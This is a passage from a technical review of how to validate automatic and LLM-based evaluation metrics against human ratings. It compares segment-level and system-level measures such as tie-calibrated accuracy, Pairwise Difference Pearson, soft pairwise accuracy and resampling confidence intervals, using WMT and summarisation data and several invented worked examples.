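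The resulting percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. A judge that declared every pair a tie would score 53.4% on the 2022 English–German data, while the best real judge scored 60.5%. On the 2024 data for the same language pair, the source-only sentinel, which can only produce ties between translations of the same input, scored 42.9%, and BLEU, even with its best threshold, scored 43.1%. Almost all of BLEU's score comes from the share of human ties, so it is little evidence that BLEU can choose between translations.

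Tie calibration normally finds the threshold on the same data that it uses to score the judge, so the threshold may not work on other data. For the learned metric BLEURT-20 on English–German, using a threshold from the 2021 data changed the accuracy on the 2022 data by only about 2%. On Chinese–English the thresholds did not transfer, probably because human raters tied 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the other. Deutsch and colleagues argue that calibrating on the test data is still fair for comparing judges, because every judge gets its best threshold.

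Perrella and colleagues dispute this, because judges with fine-grained scores can be fitted more closely to the share of ties in the data. To show this, they added random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, too little to reverse the order of any two different scores. Such noise can't make a judge better, so a fair measure should never rank the noisy copy higher. When they removed pairs with tied human ratings, however, the noisy copies ranked clearly higher than the originals. With no human ties left, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM would have come second and the original second to last. The original's ties all counted as mistakes and no threshold could remove them, while a threshold near zero could keep the noisy copy free of ties.

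Setting the threshold on separate data removes the advantage of fitting to the test set but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. When Perrella and colleagues calibrated on a fifth of the data and varied the share of human ties in it, the ranking of judges changed, and judges with fine-grained scores ranked lower if that share was far from the test data's. They still recommend using separate data. Anyone validating a judge for actual use has a more practical reason to do so, because the threshold has to be fixed before new outputs arrive.

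Giving credit for ties also assumes that outputs with the same human rating are about equally good. Gao and colleagues point out that this is more plausible for MQM, where a tie often means that a professional found no errors in either translation, than for a scale from 1 to 5, where two outputs of noticeably different quality can both get a 4.

### Counting the size of a difference

Accuracy gives a pair that differs by one punctuation error the same weight as a pair in which one translation reverses the meaning. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP) as a segment-level measure that takes size into account. For every pair of outputs i and k for the same input j, it takes the difference between the two human scores, ΔY = Y_ij − Y_kj, and the difference between the judge's two scores, ΔF = F_ij − F_kj. It then computes a single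 Pearson correlation over the differences from all inputs. Each pair enters in both directions (i minus k and k minus i), so the differences average zero and the formula reduces to

PDP = Σ ΔF·ΔY / √(Σ ΔF² × Σ ΔY²)

where the sums run over all pairs within all inputs. Here is an invented case with two inputs and two outputs for each.

| | Human scores | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 90, 88 | 80, 84 | 84, 80 |
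| Input 2 | 85, 45 | 82, 50 | 60, 64 |

Judge P gets the two-point difference wrong and the forty-point difference right. Judge Q does the opposite. Both have an accuracy of 50%. For judge P, the human differences are 2 and 40 and the judge's are −4 and 32, so

PDP = (−8 + 1280) / √(1040 × 1604) = 0.98

For judge Q, the same calculation gives −0.67. Within-input Pearson does not distinguish the two judges, because with only two outputs each input's correlation is either 1 or −1, and both judges average zero. With more outputs the problem is smaller, but each input still gets its own scale. If all but one of the translations of a sentence are perfect, a trivial error in the remaining one counts as an extreme difference.

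PDP is also closely related to pooled Pearson. DiIanni and Deutsch prove that an ordinary Pearson correlation equals the correlation of all pairwise differences between the scores. Pooled Pearson therefore includes differences between translations of different sentences, which PDP leaves out.

They compared four segment-level measures on the 26 judges, including the three sentinels, in WMT's 2024 English–German data. The table shows some of the scores, with ranks in brackets. GEMBA-ESA is an LLM judge.

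| | Within-input Pearson | Pooled Pearson | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.404 (2) | 0.459 (1) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.381 (4) | 0.311 (9) | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
| GEMBA-ESA | 0.361 (7) | 0.282 (12) | 0.507 (7) | 0.319 (9) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.298 (11) | 0.306 (10) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.000 (25) | 0.262 (13) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

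The translation-only sentinel came sixth on tie-calibrated accuracy, ahead of COMET-22 and GEMBA-ESA, even though it can't tell whether a translation has the right meaning. PDP placed it 16th. To find out why, DiIanni and Deutsch built a set of artificial judges, each of which reported only one category of human-marked error. Under tie-calibrated accuracy, a judge's score depended more on how common the errors it reported were than on how serious they were. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of errors in the category and 0.30 with their average weight, compared with 0.40 and 0.74 under PDP. A judge can therefore score well on tie-calibrated accuracy by noticing many small flaws of style, which the translation-only sentinel can do.

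In another test, DiIanni and Deutsch scored two of the extra rounds of human annotation in WMT's 2023 English–German data as if they were automatic judges, assuming that professionals should outrank any program. The two rounds ranked first and second under PDP but fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy.

DiIanni and Deutsch also took the human scores as a perfect judge and damaged them in four ways:

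- Random noise on every score lowered PDP and pooled Pearson least.
- A constant added to all the scores of one system also lowered these two least.
- A random shift for each input, applied equally to all its outputs, lowered only pooled Pearson.
- One extreme score did more damage to PDP and pooled Pearson than to the other two measures.

The weakness with extreme scores is manageable, because a validator can look for such scores and cap them. The robustness to a shift in one system's scores is less clearly an advantage. DiIanni and Deutsch reason that segment-level measures need not detect this kind of bias because system-level measures are meant to. But a service that uses the judge to pick the best of several systems' outputs would choose the favoured system too often, and a high PDP would not reveal the problem.

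WMT's 2026 round used a *screen-based* version of PDP, which compares only translations that appeared together on one of the three-output screens WMT's raters worked on. With 21 systems, there are 210 pairs of translations for each text. If each translation appears on one of seven screens, only 21 pairs remain. WMT dropped the rest because the same person scored both translations in each remaining pair, with both in view, so differences in strictness between raters cancel out. Differences in how widely raters spread their scores remain, and DiIanni and Deutsch name equal spread among raters as an assumption of PDP.

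### Judges that choose between two answers

For judges that return only a choice, the simplest measure is accuracy against human votes. Accuracy can also be measured without human scores if the right choice is known in advance. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses two test sets that pair a correct translation with an incorrect one, and counts how often the judge scores the correct one higher. Random guessing gets 50% on such a test.

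When an LLM judge is compared with human votes, the order of the answers can distort the result, because the judge may favour whichever answer it reads first. To address this, the validator runs each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and checks whether the judge's choice stays the same. The reported agreement depends heavily on how the validator treats the choices that change.

Suppose people compare a new model with an old one on 100 requests and prefer the new model's answer on 70. The judge makes a consistent choice on 60 of the requests and agrees with people on 48 of these, choosing the new model 42 times. On the other 40, it always picks whichever answer is shown first, and people preferred the new model on 28 of them.

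| How the validator counts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| New model's answer always first | 76% | 0.35 |
| New model's answer always second | 60% | 0.25 |
| Both orders, every choice counted | 68% | 0.29 |
| Both orders, changed choices counted as ties | 48% | 0.20 |
| Both orders, changed choices dropped | 80% | 0.52 |

All five rows describe the same judge. The 80% in the last row is accurate for the 60 requests where the judge chose the same output in both orders, but it is misleading unless the validator also reports that the other 40 requests were left out. Showing each pair once in random order would give a fair figure of about 68% on average, but it would not show how much of the disagreement comes from position.

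*PEAR* (2026) describes a learned translation metric that reads two translations together and predicts the difference in their quality. To address order effects, its developers train it to reverse the sign of its prediction when the translations swap places. A judge that scores each answer separately has no such order effect, but ties then depend on a threshold, as they do for translation metrics.

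Raw agreement also misleads because a judge can score well by always choosing the same model. In the example, a judge that always chose the new model would agree with people 70% of the time, more than the real judge does when every choice from both orders counts. Its kappa would be zero, but only if the validator records each choice by model. If the validator instead records "first answer" or "second answer" and the order is random, people and the judge each choose "first" about half the time. The agreement expected by chance then falls to 50%, and the same judge gets a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

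Ties in the human ratings also complicate measuring agreement. If people call 30% of pairs a tie and the judge has to pick a winner, its agreement can't exceed 70%. Dropping those pairs removes that limit but leaves only the easier cases. If the judge may also declare a tie, a three-way kappa treats picking a winner in a tied pair and picking the wrong winner as equally serious errors. Two studies that handle ties differently can therefore report very different agreement for equally good judges, so anyone validating a judge should report how they handled ties and what share of pairs were tied.

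### Yes-or-no verdicts on a single output

A judge can also give a verdict on one output without comparing it with any other. WMT added such a task in 2026. Judges had to identify translations with no errors, which could be published without a human check. The organisers measured agreement with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is the Pearson correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts:

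MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of error-free translations that the judge approves, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of faulty translations that it rejects, and FP is the number it approves. Under MCC, as under kappa, a judge gets no credit for approving everything when most translations are good.

MCC depends heavily on the judge's cut-off for approving an output. If 60 of 100 translations are free of errors, and a judge with a lenient cut-off approves 50 of those 60 and 20 of the 40 faulty ones, its MCC is 0.36. If a stricter cut-off on the same scores leads it to approve 42 good translations and 8 faulty ones, its MCC is 0.49.

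*Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an entry in this task, explains that developers could not rely on the previous year's human ratings to choose the best cut-off. Those ratings came from a different protocol with somewhat different guidelines, so the best cut-off for them might not suit the new ones. The team therefore aimed for a judge whose MCC would stay steady over a range of cut-offs, rather than for the highest MCC on the old data. The paper also shows two versions that separated good from faulty translations about equally well over all cut-offs, but whose MCC changed with the cut-off in quite different ways. A low MCC can therefore mean that a judge's scores are poor or only that its cut-off is in the wrong place, and a validator can tell which by plotting MCC against the cut-off.

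### Matching the measure to the use

Gao and colleagues compared 12 measures by computing Pearson, Spearman (Pearson on ranks) and Kendall correlations with each of the three groupings above and with system averages. They tested the measures on 32 judges, using data from six collections covering summaries, stories, dialogue, translation and descriptions of data. To see how clearly each measure separates two judges, they averaged the p-values for the differences between pairs. They also split the inputs in half at random 1,000 times and checked whether each measure ranked the judges alike on both halves. The table shows the results for Pearson, which did better than Kendall under every grouping.

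| Grouping | Average p-value (lower is better) | Consistency of the two halves (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| Within inputs | 0.128 | 0.768 |
| Within systems | 0.168 | 0.653 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that pooled Pearson is the best of the 12 measures they compared, which did not include tie-calibrated accuracy or PDP. This need not contradict Perrella and colleagues, because the two teams tested different things. A perfectly consistent measure can still give the wrong judges high scores. For example, the source-only sentinel would probably do well on both halves of a split, since hard sentences get low ratings in each. Pooling also improves consistency only slightly, from 0.768 to 0.774, so a validator loses little by comparing within inputs.

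For a service that generates several candidates for one request and shows the best, the comparison should only be between candidates for the same input. IWSLT uses within-input τ_b for this. Tie-calibrated accuracy is better if the judges differ in how coarse their scores are. If worse choices do more harm, PDP fits the use more closely, provided the validator checks for extreme scores. Lavie and colleagues used tie-calibrated accuracy for the 2025 round of WMT, the field's main competition, which has changed its segment-level measure from one year to the next.

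For a service that decides whether to publish each output, the evaluation must compare outputs from different inputs. Pearson correlation pooled across inputs, set against a baseline that sees only the source, shows whether the scores carry information about the output itself. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), computed at a cut-off chosen on earlier data, shows how well the final decisions match people's. If a judge replaces human votes, it must see each pair of answers in both orders, and kappa must be computed on which model was chosen each time.

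Anyone comparing several LLM judges should run each one the same number of times. Gao and colleagues averaged up to ten scores from GPT-4-Turbo for each output and found that its Pearson correlation with human scores rose with the number of runs, while Kendall's tau hardly changed. A judge averaged over ten runs can therefore have a higher Pearson correlation than an equally good judge run once, even if their Kendall's tau is about the same.

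## Measuring agreement on the ranking of systems

To test a judge on whole systems, a validator reduces each system's results to one human score and one judge score, and compares the two sets of scores. Several methods exist for each step, and the choice can change which judge looks best. The comparison also uses few data points, often between ten and twenty systems, so its result is less certain than one might expect from thousands of ratings.

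### From single outputs to one score per system

With ratings, a system's score is usually its mean rating over all segments. Comparing these means is fair only if every system received the same inputs, since a system could otherwise score higher because its inputs were easier.

When people and the judge choose between two answers, the simplest score is the *win rate*, the share of a system's comparisons that it wins. A system's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose four chat models are compared in three sets of 100. A beats B 75 times, B beats C 75 times, and D beats C 60 times. The win rates are 75% for A, 60% for D, 50% for B and 32.5% for C. D ranks above B, although D was compared only with C, the weakest model, and beat it less often than B did.

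The *Bradley–Terry model* corrects for the strength of opponents. It gives each system i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_k))

Two systems of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 1.10 gives the stronger one a 75% chance, or odds of three to one. A program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so C's strength can be set to 0. The fitted strengths are then 0.41 for D, 1.10 for B and 2.20 for A, which puts B above D. The model also predicts results for pairs that were never compared, so A should beat C 90% of the time and B should beat D 67% of the time. Chat leaderboards often rescale the strengths so that a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

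A single strength score per system can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also can't represent one model being better at code and another at writing letters, so the ranking depends on the mix of requests.

Validating a judge requires fitting the model twice, once to the human votes and once to the judge's choices on the same pairs of answers. A judge that sometimes picks at random will produce strengths that are closer together than the human ones, but often in the same order. It therefore makes more sense to compare the rankings, or correlate the strengths, than to compare the strengths directly. Some benchmarks avoid the model by comparing every system with the same opponent. This makes win rates comparable, but they cluster near 100% once most systems are much better than the opponent.

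### Pooled counts and averaged scores

The usual pooling of counts for BLEU and chrF gives long sentences more weight than averaging over segments does. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, show this with a simplified BLEU. If sentence i of the output has w_i words, of which m_i match the reference, and the test set has M sentences, then

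pooled score = Σ m_i / Σ w_i

averaged score = (1/M) × Σ (m_i / w_i)

Averaging sentence scores and pooling word counts across sentences can rank systems differently. In an invented test set, each system produces one sentence of 5 words and one of 45. System A matches 5 words in the short sentence and 9 in the long one, while system B matches 2 and 27. The averaged scores are 60% for A and 50% for B, but the pooled scores are 28% for A and 58% for B.

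Cavalin and colleagues computed both versions for WMT's 2023 data and correlated the system scores with human ratings.

| | MQM ratings (3 language pairs) | Direct assessment (8 language pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, pooled | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, averaged | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| chrF, pooled | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| chrF, averaged | 0.81 | 0.80 |

They conclude that researchers should stop pooling, but the pooled figures are suspiciously low. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) reports yearly averages between 0.74 and 0.96 for BLEU's system-level correlations in earlier WMT rounds. In the new study, the researchers also averaged pooled BLEU over 1,000 random resamples of each test set. That average should be almost identical to pooled BLEU on the original test set, yet the two had a correlation of only 0.53. They also found that a pooled score from a full test set was hardly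 more informative than a score from one sentence. A program that mistakenly scored only one sentence of each test set would produce this pattern, so a calculation error is a likelier explanation than a flaw in pooling.

The algebra is sound in any case, and the two versions are different judges. A validator should test the version that people will use.

### Pearson correlation and very weak systems

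Until 2013, WMT ranked judges by Spearman correlation, which penalizes swapping two nearly equal systems as much as swapping two very different ones. It switched to Pearson correlation in 2014 to account for the size of the differences between systems, according to Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*.

With so few systems, however, Pearson's sensitivity to extreme values becomes a serious problem, as an invented example with five systems shows.

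| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 73 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 40 |
| Judge average | 62 | 60 | 63 | 61 | 35 |

For the first four systems, the correlation is exactly 0, so the judge doesn't help choose between them. Including E raises the correlation to 0.99, but only because E is much worse than the rest, which is obvious without a judge.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same effect in WMT's 2019 data. The table gives some of their correlations. ESIM is a learned metric, and YiSi-2 is a reference-free judge that compares the meaning of the source and the translation.

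| Language pair | Judge | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (22 systems, 2 outliers) | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh (11 systems, 2 outliers) | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English (11 systems, 1 outlier) | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

On English–German, BLEU correlated with human ratings almost as well as ESIM did until the two outlier systems were removed. In random samples of ten of the English–German systems, every judge that Mathur and colleagues examined had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the weakest system.

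To find outliers, they measure each system's distance from the median human score s̃:

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − s̃|)

z = (s − s̃) / MAD

They remove any system whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. An extreme score distorts the mean and standard deviation, so medians work better here. In the invented example, the median is 71 and the MAD is 1.48, so E has a z of −20.9 and the other four systems have z between −1.4 and 1.4.

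The outlier test uses only human scores, because a test that also used the judge's scores could discard the systems that the judge gets badly wrong. Even so, removing outliers can hide a judge's mistakes. On Gujarati–English, most judges scored the weak system too high, and BLEU's correlation rose when that system was left out. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

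Pearson correlation is also unstable when the systems are few and close in quality. On German–English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups share three systems. WMT's organisers had noticed that correlations often dropped sharply for the top few systems, which suggested that judges fail on high-quality translations. Mathur and colleagues saw similar changes in groups of weaker systems, so small samples of similar systems may explain much of the drop.

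### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy reduces the influence of a very weak system, because each pair of systems counts equally, however far apart their scores are. In the five-system example, the judge correctly orders three of the six pairs among A, B, C and D. Adding E creates four easy pairs, which the judge also orders correctly, so accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, while the Pearson correlation rises from 0 to 0.99.

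In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi and colleagues argue that this measure also suits the usual purpose of a judge, deciding which of two systems is better. Because the measure ignores the size of score differences, they can also combine results across languages. Those sizes are not comparable across languages because some judges spread their scores more widely for one language pair than for another.

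Their data contain 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems, collected in evaluations at Microsoft between 2018 and 2021. In each evaluation, bilingual raters scored about 500 sentences from each of two to four systems. All the systems translated the same sentences, and each rater scored the same number from each system, so a strict rater affected all the averages alike. The table shows accuracies for some of the judges, first on all pairs of systems and then on pairs whose human ratings differed significantly. COMET-src is a reference-free version of COMET.

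| | All pairs | Human p below 0.05 | Human p between 0.001 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 3,344 | 1,717 | 541 |
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| COMET-src | 83.2% | 95.3% | 89.1% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 74.3% |

The last column leaves out both the near-ties and the easiest pairs. COMET's lead over BLEU is about 8 points in the middle column and 16 in the last, so including easy pairs makes the two judges look more alike than they are.

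In nearly half of the pairs, people found no significant difference, so the system they rated higher may have come out ahead only because of which sentences they rated. Accuracy still counts a judge as fully right if it matches that order and fully wrong if it doesn't. These pairs still provide some information, since the figures in the table imply that COMET matched the human order on about 70% of them and BLEU on about 60%, while guessing would match about half.

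Accuracy also treats all pairs the same, whether or not the judge's scores differ significantly. When Kocmi and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the judge's scores did, COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1% and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. However, people saw a significant difference in 17% of the pairs removed for COMET and 27% of those removed for BLEU.

Another problem is that accuracy can take only a few values. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so there are 92 possible scores, and most judges fall within a narrow range. On WMT's 2022 English–German data, Thompson and colleagues found that 21 judges received only 11 different scores, and five had the same score.

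### Soft pairwise accuracy

Thompson and colleagues proposed *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA) to give partial credit. For each pair of systems i and k, SPA compares a p-value measuring how strongly the human ratings favour system i with the corresponding p-value from the judge's scores.

Both p-values come from a permutation test. For each segment, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores or leaves them alone. It then recomputes the difference between the systems' averages, and repeats the whole process 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference in favour of i is at least as large as the original difference. A value near 0 means that i is clearly better, a value near 1 means that i is clearly worse, and 0.5 means that the scores show no difference.

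With p_h for the human ratings and p_m for the judge, SPA is the average over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs:

SPA = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − |p_h − p_m|)

Suppose the human p-value for a pair is 0.02 and the judge's is 0.30. Both favour system i, but the judge's scores give much weaker evidence, so the pair scores 1 − |0.02 − 0.30| = 0.72. The table compares this with other cases.

| Human p | Judge p | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
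|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.49 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |

In the second and third rows, people see almost no difference between the systems. A few changed ratings could move the human p-value from 0.49 to 0.51, which would reduce pairwise accuracy from 1 to 0 but lower SPA by only 0.02. In the fourth row, the judge picks the same winner as people but loses credit because it is far too confident.

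A useless judge can score above 0.5 on SPA. If it rated every pair of systems as tied, it would get about 0.5 on pairs where people are certain which system is better and nearly 1 on pairs where they see no difference. A test set with many near-ties therefore raises the scores of weak judges, so SPA values from different test sets are not directly comparable.

Thompson and colleagues tested SPA on six sets of WMT data from 2022 and 2023. When they left out some of the systems, the ranking of judges changed less under SPA than under pairwise accuracy. SPA also produced 31% more statistically significant differences between judges. On the 2022 English–German data, it separated 163 of the 210 pairs of judges, compared with 108 for pairwise accuracy. A measure that changes less when the data varies slightly is easier to rely on, but neither result proves that SPA ranks judges more correctly,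 since nobody knows the true ranking. WMT made SPA its official system-level measure in 2024, and IWSLT used it for speech translation in 2026.

The main objection to SPA is that a p-value depends on the number of test segments and how much the scores vary, as well as on the gap between two systems, so it is not an effect size. Suppose one system leads another by 1 point on average, and the difference on single segments has a standard deviation of 20 points. The p-value is about 0.16 with 400 segments and about 0.02 with 1,600, although the lead is the same.

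This can penalise a judge for being less noisy than people. For example, a human lead of 0.5 points over 400 segments, again with a standard deviation of 20, gives a p-value of 0.31. A judge that reports exactly the same lead, but with a standard deviation of 5, has a p-value of 0.02, so it gets only 0.71 for the pair.

At the other extreme, p-values stay between 0 and 1 however large the gap between two systems is. If human ratings show a 20-point gap and the judge's scores show a 4-point gap, both p-values may be close to 0, and SPA gives the judge full credit. Thompson and colleagues consider this an advantage because it limits the influence of outliers. But a company deciding whether a better system is worth its price needs to know the size of the gap. SPA can't show whether the judge measures that well, so anyone validating a judge for this purpose should also plot the judge's differences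 against the human ones.

### What ten systems can show

Ten systems form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each system appears in nine of them. If a judge puts the worst system first and ranks the other nine correctly, it gets nine pairs wrong and has an accuracy of 80%. A formula that treats the pairs as independent would give this accuracy a standard error of 6 percentage points. But all nine errors come from misplacing one system, and with a different tenth system the accuracy might have been 100%.

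Resampling gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) describe three methods, which resample the systems, the inputs or both. Each method draws at random with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all, and then recomputes the agreement. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

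- Resampling inputs keeps the systems fixed. The interval shows how much the result could change if the same systems answered new inputs of the same kind.
- Resampling systems keeps the inputs fixed. The interval applies to new systems of the same kind on these particular inputs.
- Resampling both gives an interval for new systems on new inputs, which is the usual situation for someone who adopts a judge.

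To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and inputs of three summarisation data sets in half. They computed a 95% interval on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. The judge was QAEval, which writes questions from a reference summary and counts how many the new summary answers. The table shows how often the interval succeeded for system-level Pearson correlation. The Fisher formula is the standard textbook method and assumes normally distributed scores.

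| | TAC 2008 (58 systems, 48 inputs) | SummEval (16 systems, 100 inputs) | REALSumm (25 systems, 100 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resampling inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Resampling only inputs did worst on every data set. The resulting intervals are correct for the systems tested, but they give too much confidence about new systems.

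When systems are resampled for a pairwise measure, the program should skip any pair that matches a system with its own copy. A resample of ten systems contains only about 6.5 different ones on average, so such pairs are to be expected. They always tie, and SPA would give them full credit.

The intervals are often wide. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives the example of ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. On SummEval, the 95% interval for its correlation with human ratings runs from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could be nearly useless or very good.

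They found that running the judge on more articles narrows such intervals, even without more human ratings. SummEval's 100 rated articles come from a test set of 11,490, and researchers run the judge on the full set when they compare systems. Using the full test set for the judge's averages, but still only 100 articles for the human averages, made the intervals 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm. The remaining uncertainty comes largely from the human ratings. Human rankings of the systems based on two random samples of 100 rated articles had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85.

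This method suits correlations and pairwise accuracy but not SPA. If the judge scored thousands of segments, nearly all of its p-values would be close to 0 or 1, while the human p-values would stay moderate, so both sets should come from the same segments.

### Testing whether one judge is better than another

Two judges' confidence intervals can overlap even when one judge is reliably better, because both intervals depend on the same human ratings and tend to move together. A validator should therefore test the difference directly. For several years WMT used Williams' test, which compares two correlations that share a variable but assumes normally distributed scores.

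Deutsch and colleagues proposed a permutation test in a 2021 paper. The test puts the scores of two automatic judges, X and Y, on the same scale and computes how much better X agrees with people than Y does. It then repeatedly swaps X's and Y's scores at random and recomputes the difference. The p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a larger difference than the original difference.

As with confidence intervals, the conclusion depends on how the test swaps scores. Swapping all the scores for an input together supports a conclusion about new inputs but the same systems, while swapping all the scores for a system together supports one about new systems on the same inputs. Swapping each output's scores separately is meant to cover both, and in a simulation it detected real differences more often than Williams' test. When Deutsch and colleagues applied their tests to summarisation,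 only QAEval and BERTScore were significantly better than ROUGE in several settings.

Thompson and colleagues swapped scores by input when they tested for significant differences between judges under SPA. Their finding that 163 pairs of judges differed significantly on English–German therefore applies to the 14 translation systems in that test, and fewer pairs might differ significantly on other systems.

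WMT has also used such tests to sort judges into groups. It starts with the best judge and adds the next ones to the same group until one is significantly worse than any judge already in it. That judge starts a new group. Two judges can end up in different groups even if the difference between them is not significant. Running many tests can also produce false positives. With 210 pairs of judges and a threshold of 0.05, chance could produce ten or more significant results even if all the judges were equally good.

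### How the choice of systems changes the result

Systems are easier for a judge to rank when they differ widely in quality. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) point out that collections such as REALSumm include summarisers from several years, some about 5 ROUGE points apart. In the recent papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement was only 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the single-word version. They therefore recomputed Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by an amount within a chosen range. For pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, ROUGE's correlation with human rankings was close to zero. BERTScore and QAEval also did much worse on close pairs than on all pairs.

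Part of that drop probably occurs because people's rankings of similar systems are also unreliable. The estimate is rough, too, because there are few close pairs. Even so, a high correlation over a wide range of systems is no evidence that a half-point gain in ROUGE is real.

Mathur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for translation. Even when BLEU scored one system 3 to 5 points higher than another, human ratings showed no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. Both teams selected pairs by the judge's score difference, which shows how far a user can trust a gap of a given size.

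The choice of systems in a test can also favour one kind of judge over another. Translation researchers distinguish *adequacy*, how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, from *fluency*, how grammatical and natural it is. An MQM score adds up the penalties for errors in both. Here are two invented sets of three systems, where lower scores are better.

| | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
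|---|---|---|---|
| First set: A, B, C | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 7, 9 |
| Second set: D, E, F | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 4, 1 | 11, 9, 7 |

The ranking by total score depends on which component varies more between the systems. A judge that measured only adequacy would therefore rank the first set perfectly and the second set backwards, while one that measured only fluency would do the opposite.

In WMT's data from 2023 and 2024, that component was adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues found that adequacy and fluency scores ranked the two systems differently in 26% to 33% of pairs, depending on the data set. In those pairs, the total MQM score gave the same ranking as adequacy 86% of the time. Heavier penalties for adequacy errors could explain some of this, regardless of which systems took part. To isolate the effect of the choice of systems, the team divided the variation between systems by the variation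 within them, which cancels any constant weighting. The ratio averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the choice of systems also contributed.

The team then built artificial systems from the existing translations. One system received the most adequate translation of every segment, the next received the second most adequate, and so on. They built a second series in the same way, using fluency. Adequacy and fluency varied to a similar degree across the combined test set. On this test set, CometKiwi 22 XXL, whose scores reflect adequacy more than fluency, fell from first to seventh of 13 judges on pairwise accuracy, while a version of MetricX that the team had trained rose from seventh to third.

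Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, argue that such artificial systems are unrealistic, because each one is unusually consistent from segment to segment. SPA is sensitive to this, since less variation makes p-values more extreme. They keep the real systems and give them different weights instead. The weights control the balance

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

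where both variances are between systems. For the two invented sets above, β is 0.9 and 0.1. In 11 sets of WMT data from 2021 to 2024, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.995 with all systems weighted equally. Their program finds the most even weights that produce a chosen β, and each pair then counts in SPA in proportion to the product of its two systems' weights.

Changing β reordered several versions of MetricX and XCOMET on the 2023 Chinese–English data but hardly affected their order on the 2024 English–German data. The method can't make up for a lack of variety among the systems. Almost all the variation in the 2024 Japanese–Chinese data was in adequacy, so no reasonable weights could produce a test of fluency. No single value of β is correct for every use, since a publisher of technical manuals may want a test dominated by adequacy and a publisher of novels may not.

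Shayegh and Kazemi also removed one system at a time from each data set and ranked the judges again with SPA. The average Kendall's tau between two such rankings ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. At 0.67, about one in six pairs of judges changes order. Holding β fixed did not make the rankings more stable, so the balance of adequacy and fluency is not the main cause. They leave the cause an open question. A validator can run the same check without collecting new ratings. If the preferred judge loses its lead when a single system is removed, the test has too few systems to choose between the judges.

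## Why the two levels can disagree

Two findings can look like disagreement between the levels. A single judge may agree poorly with people on single outputs but closely on whole systems, as BLEU did in the results that *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* cites. Or the better of two judges at scoring single outputs may be the worse one at ranking systems.

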